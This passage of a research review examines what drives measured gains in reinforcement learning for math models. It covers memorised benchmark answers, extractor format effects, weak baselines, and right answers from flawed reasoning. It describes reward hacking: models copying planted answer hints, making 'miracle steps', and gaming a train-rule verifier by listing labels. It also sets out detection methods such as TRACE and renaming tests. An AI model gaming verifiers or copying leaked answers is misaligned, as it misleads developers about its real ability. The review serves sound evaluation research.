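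The researchers first repeated the partial-prompt test. After training, the model completed more of the missing text of the leaked MATH-500 questions, but its completions on LiveMathBench did not clearly change. This is better evidence of recall than exposure alone would be, because it concerns the questions on which the model's score had risen. In a run with incorrect rewards, the correct MATH-500 answers became more probable, while the full text became less probable. In Llama and OLMo models, both the answers and the full text became less probable.

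To locate the change, Yan and colleagues copied internal activity from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. Copying worked well up to layer 20 of 28, but its effect dropped sharply at layer 21. Because copying also worked in much earlier layers, this test alone does not show where the change happens. Other measures pointed to layers 18 to 20, where the model's internal states for leaked and stable questions moved apart fastest. They conclude that these layers trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer and that the layers from 21 onwards adapt to the signal.

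They then intervened in the trained model. The neurons in the table are in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that researchers often associate with stored knowledge.

| Intervention | Leaked questions | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the original feed-forward weights in layers 18–20 | MATH-500 falls from 98% to 86%, MinervaMath from 88% to 72% | "Leaked" questions stay at 70% |
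| Restore them in layers 21–22 | MATH-500 falls by 6 points, MinervaMath by 10 | "Leaked" questions stay at 70% |
| Weaken ten selected neurons in layer 18 | Accuracy falls by 3.8 points | No consistent effect |
| Strengthen the same neurons | Accuracy rises by 4.4 points | No consistent effect |

The interventions show that these layers contribute to the higher score, but it is uncertain whether they do so through recall. The label "leaked" also covers questions that the model newly gets right because of better formatting or luck. In the layer tests, the base model had already solved 78 percent of the MATH-500 questions with that label before training.

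Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath, a set of 272 quantitative problems, as contaminated. But in the tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4 percent of the MinervaMath questions from the 60 percent fragments, almost as low a rate as on LiveMathBench. Restoring layers 18 to 20 still reduced accuracy more on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, so these layers may do something other than retrieve memorised test answers.

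The steering experiment has a similar problem, because its method for choosing neurons favours those linked to the tokens of the correct answer. Strengthening these neurons could make that answer more likely whether the model had memorised it or derived it.

One published example asks for a + b when −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 is written as a < x < b. The successful response solves it in three steps, and the failed one doesn't add 1 to the upper bound, which looks like an ordinary slip. Recall is a plausible explanation for another example, an infinite sum of Fibonacci fractions that equals 2. With the selected neurons strengthened, the model wrote down partial sums that rose past 2.5 and then gave the answer 2, which contradicts its working.

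Yan and colleagues also built a detector that weakens the suspect neurons only when a prompt resembles the leaked cases. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and 19 of them became wrong again, about 15 percent of the 128. Some of the 19 may be side effects of disturbing the model. The detector never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the unchanged scores there show that it was selective but don't show that weakening the neurons would have been harmless.

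### Newer models and ageing benchmarks

Qwen3 shows the same signs of exposure as Qwen2.5. Wu and colleagues gave the base versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters 60 percent of each MATH-500 question, and the models completed 21.8, 32.0 and 43.6 percent of the questions. After Qwen's own post-training (the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining), those rates fell to 5.2, 5.8 and 7.4 percent.

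The lower figures don't mean that post-training erased the memory, because a model trained to answer users may start solving a fragment instead of completing it. The post-trained 8-billion-parameter version still gave the right answer to 21.4 percent of the fragments. Developers should therefore test the base model as well as the finished one. The internal evidence is weaker for Qwen3. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B gained strongly from incorrect rewards but did not show the same result when they copied activity between layers.

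The AIME results show that a contest can enter a model's training data in well under a year. The 2024 contest took place early that year, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, released that September, could complete 6 of the 30 problems when given 60 percent of the text. Qwen3 appeared about three months after the 2025 contest, and none of its three base versions could complete any of the 2025 problems. AIME 2025 was a fresh test for those models, but it may not be for a model trained in 2026.

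A difference in scores between old and new contests can also reflect difficulty as well as exposure. Averaged over 16 attempts without a template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 6.9 percent on AIME 2025. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also dropped, from 5.4 to 0.4 percent, although its base version could not complete any question from either year when given the first 60 percent of the text. The 2025 problems were probably harder for both models, so contamination may not explain all of Qwen's drop.

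### How recall can hide an exploit

Recalling a right answer is not a learned exploit, because the verifier is correct to accept it. But recall can raise held-out accuracy when the reward is uninformative, and it can hide the damage when a policy games the reward.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems, 200 of which were in the pretraining data, and the policy starts at 50 percent accuracy on both groups. Training makes recall easier, and accuracy on the 200 familiar problems rises to 80 percent. The policy also learns to exploit the verifier in some cases where it used to solve the problem, and accuracy on the 300 new problems falls to 45 percent. Total accuracy still rises from 50 to 59 percent. Reporting the two groups separately would show the drop on the new problems.

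Contamination of the training problems also affects the reward. A policy that recalls their answers gets more reward without solving more problems, and this is not a verifier error when the answers are correct. But if a published answer is wrong, rewarding a policy for recalling it is a false positive.

Fresh problems remove the benefit of recalling test answers, but if the grader shares a fault with the verifier, exploiting that fault would still raise the score. Generated problems can avoid both issues, because a program can produce an unlimited number of new problems and compute each answer exactly. But they cover a much narrower range of mathematics, so a policy may do well on them and still exploit the verifier on problems with words, units or symbolic answers.

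## How much of a gain can come from answer format?

Even on a new problem with a correct reference answer, an extractor has to find the model's answer before a grader can mark it. Answer format can therefore account for most of a measured gain if the base model often puts right answers where the extractor misses them, but almost none if the base model already writes its answers in the expected place. Both situations occur on standard mathematics benchmarks.

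### The same answer in a new place

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K. Before training, the model worked out the right answer, 7, but left out the answer tags that the strict grader required, so it got no credit. After reinforcement learning, it did essentially the same arithmetic, added the tags and got full credit.

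The format gain is the part of a score increase that comes from answering in the expected format, which reduces false negatives (correct answers the verifier rejects). A learned exploit instead adds false positives (wrong answers the verifier accepts). The trained model deserves credit for the newly accepted answers because they are right, and using the expected format is useful. But the model solves no more problems than before, so the format gain is not evidence of better mathematics.

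An extractor creates a format gain only if it misses a larger share of the base model's right answers than of the trained model's. If it misses the same share from both, it only understates the improvement.

### Scoring stored outputs twice

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the format gain in published models without training anything. The method has four steps:

1. Generate responses from a base model and its trained successor on the same questions, and store them.
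2. Score the responses with an extractor copied from public code. The difference in accuracy between the two models is the reported gain.
3. Score the same responses with a second extractor, fixed for both models, that accepts an explicitly stated answer either in a box or in the text, for example after "the answer is".
4. Subtract the second gain from the first.

In symbols:

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

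format share = format gain / reported gain

A question counts as wrong if the fixed extractor finds no stated answer, because otherwise a model could raise its score by giving unreadable answers to the hard questions.

Lyu's main example compares Qwen2.5-7B with a version of it from SimpleRL-Zoo, a set of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models, on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark. On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxed answers marks the first response wrong and the second right.

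Over all 500 questions, the reported gain with that extractor was 30.6 points. With the fixed extractor, the gain was 9.8 points, so answer format accounted for the other 20.8 points, or 68 percent of the reported gain.

Even the remaining 9.8 points are probably too many. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, another public extractor found the right answer, mostly because the base model had written out its chosen option in full on a separate line. Five extractors gave very different gains on the same stored responses:

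| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | The last box | +30.6 points |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 points |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box, or an answer stated in the text | +9.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 point |
| simple-evals | A line of the form "Answer: X" | −1.8 points |

The loss in the last row says little about the models, because the prompt did not ask for an "Answer:" line.

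Lyu repeated the calculation on ARC-Challenge and two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Each comparison covered one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one public extractor. In the 46 comparisons where the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could read enough of both models' responses, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. The format share, which is the total format gain divided by the total reported gain, was 82 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 77 to 87.

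The models' use of boxes explains the difference. When the fixed extractor found an answer, the response contained a box 29.5 percent of the time for the base models and 66.9 percent of the time for the trained models. Asking for a box in the prompt narrowed the difference but did not remove it. The format share was 86 percent without that request and 79 percent with it.

As a check, Lyu replaced the fixed extractor with language models that shared no code with it. Two of them read 2,720 responses, and a third settled their disagreements. Lyu showed them each question, its options and one response, but not the correct answer or the name of the model that wrote the response. Based on their readings, 77 percent of the reported gain was format gain.

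When the fixed extractor found a letter in a response, these readers chose the same one 98.6 percent of the time. They also often found a letter where the extractor found none, and those answers were right more often for the trained models. The sample is too small to tell whether 77 and 82 percent really differ, and no person has read the responses.

### Where the 82 percent applies

The 82 percent applies to multiple-choice questions outside the mathematics the models were trained on. Even there, it depends heavily on which public extractor is used. The format share was 85 and 83 percent for the two extractors that read only boxes, but 56 percent for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text.

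Lyu also chose which extractors to use on which benchmarks, and the code repositories mostly don't use the same pairings, so the result can't be used to estimate how much of the gains in published papers comes from format. It does show that format could contribute to those gains, because at least 13 of the 17 published results Lyu surveyed relied on answers extracted from generated text.

Including comparisons without a clearly positive gain lowers the share to 75 percent. The four pairs also come from one group's releases, and the three Qwen pairs account for nearly all of the reported gain.

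The one larger pair with enough gains to analyse, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, had a format share of 2.1 percent, with an interval from −18.5 to 19.9. When the prompt asked for a box, the base model used one in 99.2 percent of its responses, so there were few unboxed answers for the extractors to miss. The reported gain was 6.4 points in both comparisons with this prompt, and 5.8 of those points remained with the fixed extractor.

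The 2.1 percent depends mostly on the other prompt, where the close agreement between the gains measured with the two extractors seems to be partly chance. On that prompt, the MATH extractor could get an answer from at most 3 percent of the base model's responses and 12 to 19 percent of the trained model's. The fixed extractor worked on most of the responses from both models and gave a gain of similar size, but the two gains came from different answers. A single pair is also not enough to tell whether model size, the training method or the base model made the difference.

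On math problems with free-form answers, the gain from answer format was close to zero for extractors that read the boxed answer. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96 to 97 percent of the readable responses from both base and trained models contained a box. The average gain was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor.

Three other extractors, two of which take the last number in a response, gave gains 21 to 27 percent smaller than the fixed extractor. Poor extraction can therefore also hide improvement.

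Gains on multiple-choice math tests may depend more on answer format. On two such tests, AQuA-RAT and SAT-Math, the average gain fell from 18.5 points with the public extractors to 5.3 with the fixed one. These averages come from ten comparisons, and the share of the gain attributed to format drops from 72 percent to between 20 and 23 percent when Lyu includes comparisons without a clear gain.

### Large format gains on GSM8K and MATH-500

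Other experiments found large format gains on the same two free-form benchmarks. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and measured its strict and lenient accuracy. Strict accuracy, like the training reward, requires the right answer in the trained format. Lenient accuracy also accepts a right answer elsewhere in the response, taking the last number if necessary. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) makes a similar comparison on GSM8K with three models.

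| Experiment | Test | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 64.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Chang and colleagues, SmolLM2 1.7B | GSM8K | 31.3 points | 5.2 points |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 13.9 points | −0.2 points |
| Du and colleagues, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K | 23 points | 5 points |
| Du and colleagues, same run | MATH-500 | 13 points | 3 points |

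The last row matters most for held-out accuracy. Training on grade-school problems raised the score on competition problems by 13 points, but about 10 of those points came from format. A developer who saw only the total could mistake the format gain for more general reasoning. In Du and colleagues' four other runs, strict accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4 to 12 points, while lenient accuracy changed by −2 to +4 points.

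These results are compatible with Lyu's near-zero figure because the models differed in how often they used the required format before training. Du and colleagues' model used it in only about 9 percent of responses, whereas Lyu's base models already boxed almost every answer. The 7-billion-parameter result from Chang and colleagues shows that size alone does not remove the problem. The prompt and the strictness of the scorer also affect the gain from format.

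Du and colleagues also tested whether changes in formatting could produce the higher scores on their own. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find what training had strengthened. The strongest of these features responded mainly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. The researchers then added these features to the activity of the untrained model:

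| | Untrained | Untrained, with added features | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Strict accuracy | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Lenient accuracy | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

Adding the features reproduced the rise in strict accuracy without any training. The differences in lenient accuracy are within the margins of error, so we cannot tell from these figures whether either intervention improved the mathematics.

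Longer training did seem to improve the answers themselves. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy was 40.8 percent, up from 30.0 percent for the untrained model. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0 to 40.8 percent. By this measure, about 25 of the 35.8 points of strict gain came from format and 10.8 from better answers.

The final strict and lenient scores were equal, and 98.3 percent of responses used the required format. The model could then gain almost nothing more from format, so any further rise in strict accuracy would have to come from something else. Du and colleagues also found that about 86 percent of feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. Format is therefore more likely to explain an early jump in accuracy than a rise late in a long run.

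Lyu cites work by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) on training with a single example, where a reward for format alone recovered most of the gain. But a gain from a format reward doesn't necessarily come from better formatting, because the reward can also change how a model solves problems. Shao and colleagues' format reward seems to have changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's approach by making it write more code.

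### Prompts that lower the baseline

A gain can also look large because the prompt made the base model perform badly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Accuracy before training |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's template, with separate tags for reasoning and answer | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own mathematics template | 50.6% |
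| Four worked examples | 61.6% |
| The question alone | 69.0% |

After reinforcement learning with Qwen's template, the model scored 80.0 percent. That is a gain of 29.4 points over the untrained model with the same template, but 11.0 points over the untrained model given the question alone. The 29.4-point gain correctly describes the change under one fixed prompt, but the 11.0-point gain is better evidence of how much training added to what the model could already do.

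Liu and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model with three different prompts. Before training, its average score on five benchmarks was 7.9 percent with DeepSeek-R1's template, 24.2 percent with Qwen's and 33.1 percent with the question alone. With a suitable set of training problems, all three runs reached about 40 percent. The measured gains were therefore about 32, 16 and 7 points, even though the final policies were about equally good. Liu and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable template destroys some of the model's ability and that reinforcement learning then rebuilds it.

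A better extractor cannot correct for this, because it cannot recover an answer that the model never wrote. In a pilot with a different prompt, Lyu found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave no readable answer to 45 percent of MMLU questions, compared with 24 percent for its trained successor. With the fixed extractor, 12.4 points of the 18.0-point gain remained. But among responses with a readable answer, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8 and 56.7 percent, so most of the gain came from stating an answer more often.

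Adding worked examples to the prompt is one way to set a fairer baseline. In a comparison by Du and colleagues, examples raised the untrained model's score on GSM8K from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, while the trained model scored 76.0 percent without them. On MATH-500, a harder test, examples raised the untrained model's score from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, while the trained model scored 61.4 percent. Prompting could replace nearly all of the training gain on GSM8K, but only about a third of it on MATH-500. Examples can also suggest a method, so not all of the improvement they bring comes from format.

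Some of the improvement reported in published papers may also have come from underestimating the starting model. Lyu describes an essay in which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the base-model scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with official scores. Most of the papers gave lower scores than the official ones, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list answer format and parsing among the causes.

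### Unfinished responses

A limit on response length can also make a model lose marks on problems it can solve. If the limit cuts off a response before its final answer, the grader usually marks it wrong, however good the working was. Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and writes long solutions. Its MATH-500 score was 60.1 percent with a limit of 3,000 tokens and 88.1 percent with a limit of 8,000.

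Base models can also reach the token limit because they have not learned to stop. The Qwen2.5-1.5B base model in Lyu's study reached the 2,048-token limit on 98.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, and the fixed extractor could find an answer in only 6.7 percent of its responses. A policy that learned only to answer briefly and stop would gain many points over such a baseline.

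Truncation does not explain Lyu's main result, however. When neither model reached the limit, the difference in how often they used boxes was wider.

The reward can encourage shorter responses during training. If a verifier gives no reward to truncated rollouts, it penalises some correct reasoning as well as incorrect reasoning, and Gupta and Joshi describe this penalty as a form of reward noise. They report that excluding truncated rollouts from the update helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. A model that learns to finish within a limit has become more efficient, but a developer should test both models with a longer limit before concluding that it has become better at mathematics.

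### When format is a serious confound for math accuracy

A developer can estimate the largest possible format gain before training starts. Let b be the percentage of all questions that the base model answers correctly but the extractor misses, and let t be the same percentage for the trained model. If the extractor accepts no wrong answers, then

format gain = b − t

Since t cannot be negative, the format gain cannot exceed b. The untrained model in Du and colleagues' feature experiment had a lenient accuracy of 27.5 percent and a strict accuracy of 5.0 percent, so format alone could have added up to 22.5 points. If a base model already boxes nearly every answer, b is small, so format can add very little.

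Format is therefore a serious confound when the base model rarely uses the required format, the extractor accepts only that format, and training is short. It matters much less when the base model already answers in the expected place, or when accuracy keeps rising long after nearly every response has the right format.

The baseline can be unfair even when b is small. Lyu found almost no format gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but in Liu and colleagues' tests, changing the prompt moved that model's starting score by 18.4 points. For a fair baseline, the base model needs its best prompt, enough tokens to finish, and an extractor that can read its answers.

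Rescoring stored responses takes little compute. Lyu's main set of responses took about 30 hours of GPU time to generate, and every later step ran on a laptop. However, a very permissive second extractor can find answers that the model never gave. In Lyu's pilot, one such extractor did this in 10.0 percent of the base model's responses and 4.2 percent of the trained model's. Reading a sample of the responses where the two extractors disagree would show which one is wrong.

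## Can correct final answers come from invalid reasoning?

Correct final answers sometimes come from invalid reasoning, and an answer check cannot detect this because it evaluates only the result. A policy can reach the right number by guessing, remembering it, copying a hint, or making errors that cancel. Even a verifier with no false positives or false negatives rewards all of these as fully as a sound solution. Comparing training reward with an oracle reward doesn't reveal the invalid reasoning if the oracle also checks only answers.

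### Three wrong counts and a right total

In one 2024 AIME problem, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random. Contestants must find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. They write this probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n as their answer.

There are 256 colourings, so the task is to count the ones that work. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reproduce a solution by the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which counted them by number of blue corners:

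| Blue corners | Colourings that work | Model's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 28 | 20 |
| 3 | 56 | 40 |
| 4 | 22 | 46 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

With two or three blue corners, every colouring works, but the model wrongly excluded some in which blue corners were adjacent. With four blue corners, it excluded too few colourings. The undercounts of 8 and 16 cancelled the overcount of 24, so the model gave the right answer, 115 + 256 = 371.

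This may be luck, since Wen and colleagues searched a very large number of attempts for flawed solutions with right answers. The model may also have steered its solution towards a total it had memorized, because the contest took place before the model's release. We can't tell which explanation is correct from a single response.

### Is the target the answer or the derivation?

Whether such a solution counts as a verifier exploit depends on what the developer meant to reward. Gupta and Joshi note that counting only the final answer is itself a choice, and a stricter developer could call the octagon solution a false positive.

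There are good reasons to grade only the final answer. The AIME does this, so a contestant who spots a pattern in three cases and extends it to the correct integer gets full credit. Flawed reasoning doesn't matter to someone who needs only the number, as long as the number is correct. A model's written steps may also differ from the process that produced its answer, in which case grading them reveals little about how the model works.

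The argument for checking the derivation is that developers treat benchmark accuracy as evidence about problems nobody has posed yet, and a remembered or leaked answer is no evidence about those. A student who reads a solution with invalid reasoning also learns a false argument. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, call right answers from unsound reasoning a form of reward hacking.

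The octagon solution is not a learned exploit as defined here, because a learned exploit earns reward for wrong answers. But it still weakens the first step of the inference from two rising curves, because accuracy gained through invalid reasoning is not an improvement in mathematics.

### Scoring the answer and the reasoning together

Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K responses has the right answer. Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions on this measure when K is large, and concluded that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. In response to this finding, Wen and colleagues suspected that lucky answers inflate the base model's score, because with many attempts it becomes likely that at least one will be right by chance.

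Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. For n responses to a problem, D of which meet both conditions,

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (n − D choose K) / (n choose K)

Ordinary Pass@K uses the number of right answers in place of D. Suppose 16 of 64 responses reach the right answer, but only 4 of those use sound reasoning. Pass@8 is then about 91 percent, and CoT-Pass@8 is about 42 percent.

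In a comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, the trained model scored higher on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC problems because the base model could solve most of them within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model did not improve.

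An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning. It read each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues report separate results for requiring at least one approval, a majority or all three. They checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems but give no error rate. Repeated readings reduce the effect of random errors, but they don't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

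The judge's leniency alone probably doesn't explain the gap. At K = 1,024, one false approval is enough to count a problem as solved, which would tend to help the base model if it produces more flawed solutions with right answers. But a judge biased toward the trained model's writing style could widen the gap, and the hand checks don't measure that bias.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training run and scored the reasoning throughout. The share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first steps, which supports their claim that answer rewards improve reasoning. But after 180 steps, when the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning.

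### Why answer rewards tend to favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues explain the improvement with a theorem. Let α be the probability of a right answer given sound reasoning, β the probability given unsound reasoning, and p the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

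If α is greater than β, training favours sound reasoning on average. This matches the earlier result for noisy verifiers, because an answer check is a noisy check of reasoning. Its false-positive rate is β and its false-negative rate is 1 − α, so J equals α − β.

The theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one category, which can hide a shortcut that works unusually well. In this invented group, the policy remembers the answer in a tenth of its rollouts:

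| How the policy gets its answer | Share of rollouts | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 40% | 90% | +0.84 |
| Memory | 10% | 100% | +1.04 |
| Other unsound reasoning | 50% | 4% | −0.88 |

The average advantage of unsound reasoning is negative (−0.56), as the theorem requires, yet GRPO reinforces recall more strongly than sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce a bias that happens to give right answers. The theorem also covers only the training problems, so it does not guarantee that better reasoning carries over to other problems.

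### Solutions that jump to the answer

Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with a reward for the final answer alone. Four annotators then examined its solutions on four mathematics benchmarks and sorted the flaws behind right answers into six types:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
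| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Confused working, then the correct x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A student might lose a mark for forgetting to rule out x = 0, but the same omission by the model is weak evidence that it can't solve the problem. A miracle step is much stronger evidence. In one case, the model solved a wrong equation, got x = −827 and wrote the correct value, 73, on the next line.

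The form of the question can also hide a wrong result. One solution found a probability of 9/20 where the correct value was 7/22. The question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both fractions.

To check whether the model was recalling answers, Mang and colleagues made it answer without any reasoning and kept its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer for about 6 percent of problems. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83 percent of problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63 percent of those whose solutions had other flaws.

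This is consistent with the model memorizing some answers and jumping to them when its reasoning fails. But Mang and colleagues say the evidence is only correlational. The annotated sample has 21 miracle steps, so a difference of 20 percentage points amounts to about four cases.

They then trained a second model with a reward for the whole solution. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme, and a smaller model used it to score solutions from 0 to 10. The results on AIME 2024 after 1,024 attempts per problem were:

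| Training reward | At least one right answer | At least one right answer with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Marking scheme | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because longer solutions leave more room for mistakes. The experiment compares two trained models, so it doesn't show whether answer rewards made miracle steps more common than in the base model.

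Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether the reasoning was sound. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts (an F1 of 0.90), and the human check found no bias towards the model trained on its marking schemes. Smaller judges did much worse. A 4-billion-parameter model with the list of flaws in its prompt reached about 0.55, and a 7-billion-parameter model built to score reasoning steps reached 0.38. Wen and colleagues used neither of these smaller judges, but the low scores are a reason to be cautious about any judge whose accuracy has not been measured.

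More capable models make the same mistakes less often. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems on which their small model had used flawed reasoning every time it reached the right answer. On these problems, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems, because these 32 were chosen for producing flawed reasoning.

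### How early is the reward secured?

A careful reader can spot a miracle step, but a policy can also write plausible working for an answer it took from elsewhere. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) set this up by putting the correct answer before each math question, disguised as the problem's number. Although the answer check stayed accurate, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to copy the hint.

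One problem is to count the irregular triangles whose corners are also corners of a cube, and the correct answer is 24. Without the hint, the trained model subtracted the 8 regular triangles from the total of 56 and answered 48. With the hint, it began with a wrong result, appeared to correct itself and answered 24.

Their detection method, TRACE, measures how much of the reasoning the model needs:

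1. Cut the written reasoning at several points.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately, and repeat this five times.
3. Plot the average reward against the fraction of the reasoning used, and calculate the area under the curve.

A model that can answer correctly from the start earns the reward at every cut, so the area is close to 1, while a model that needs its reasoning to reach the answer earns little until near the end. TRACE flags a response if its area exceeds the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

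In this set-up, TRACE reached an F1 close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning stayed near 0.7. When only about a quarter of the training problems contained hints, TRACE still scored above 0.8. On a programming version of the test, TRACE reached 0.6 and the model that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1.

Wang and colleagues replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and labelled a response as a hack if the model then failed, so they did not need a judge to identify hacks. This directly tests whether the answer depended on the hint, but they had planted the hints themselves, and ordinary leaks may be harder to find.

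TRACE measures when the answer becomes available but does not identify its source. An easy problem, a remembered answer or a guess from a short list of options can give the same early reward as an exploit. A model that has learned to keep writing after it has solved a problem will also score higher without cheating. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this with clean questions but have not tested the correction.

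### Testing the same output on a renamed problem

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies a logic task in which a program can test whether a model found a general rule. Each problem describes some toy trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The original checker applies the model's output to the listed trains and accepts it if every label is correct.

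A model can pass by listing the labels, for example "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". Some outputs looked like a rule but were still a list, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1", with a car named for each eastbound train.

The test gives every train and car a new name, keeps their colours and other properties, and applies the same output again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the original names fails because those names no longer exist. The comparison requires neither a judge of the reasoning nor access to the model's internals.

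| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 problems |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | just over 80 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3 7B | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral-3 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models they classed as trained without RLVR took the shortcut, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The two OLMo-3 models were trained with RLVR and took no shortcuts, so this training doesn't always produce the behaviour. OLMo-3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer, took some shortcuts.

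Helff and colleagues got better evidence of cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps and changing only the checker. With the original checker, the reward on renamed problems levelled off halfway through while the training reward kept rising, and the gap between them reached 3.5 points out of 10. When the training reward came from the check on renamed problems instead, the gap stayed near zero.

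The task asked for a rule, so a list of labels is a wrong answer. The checker accepts it anyway, so the first run learned an exploit. The same outputs would have been correct if the developer had wanted only the labels.

### When do altered mathematics problems expose a shortcut?

Held-out accuracy gives some protection against luck. A blind guess matches an AIME answer one time in a thousand, so a large rise on new problems means that whatever method the policy uses now works more often, but the written derivation may still be invalid. A shortcut also keeps working if the held-out problems share the feature it depends on. For example, a policy that copies hints will score well on a test that also leaks them, and its score will drop once the hints are removed or wrong.

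The renaming test doesn't transfer directly to mathematics, because a final number doesn't show the method used to reach it. The developer has to alter the problem in a way that changes the answer, then ask for a new response. Changing only the names doesn't expose recall, since the remembered answer is still correct.

Altering a problem exposes a flawed method only if the change breaks the coincidence that led the method to the right answer. In one of Mang and colleagues' examples, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds, the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model undid six single moves instead of six rounds of three. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because every two rounds return the point to where it was. If the question had said four rounds, undoing four single moves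 would have given (−7, 3) instead of the correct answer, which is still (−7, −1).

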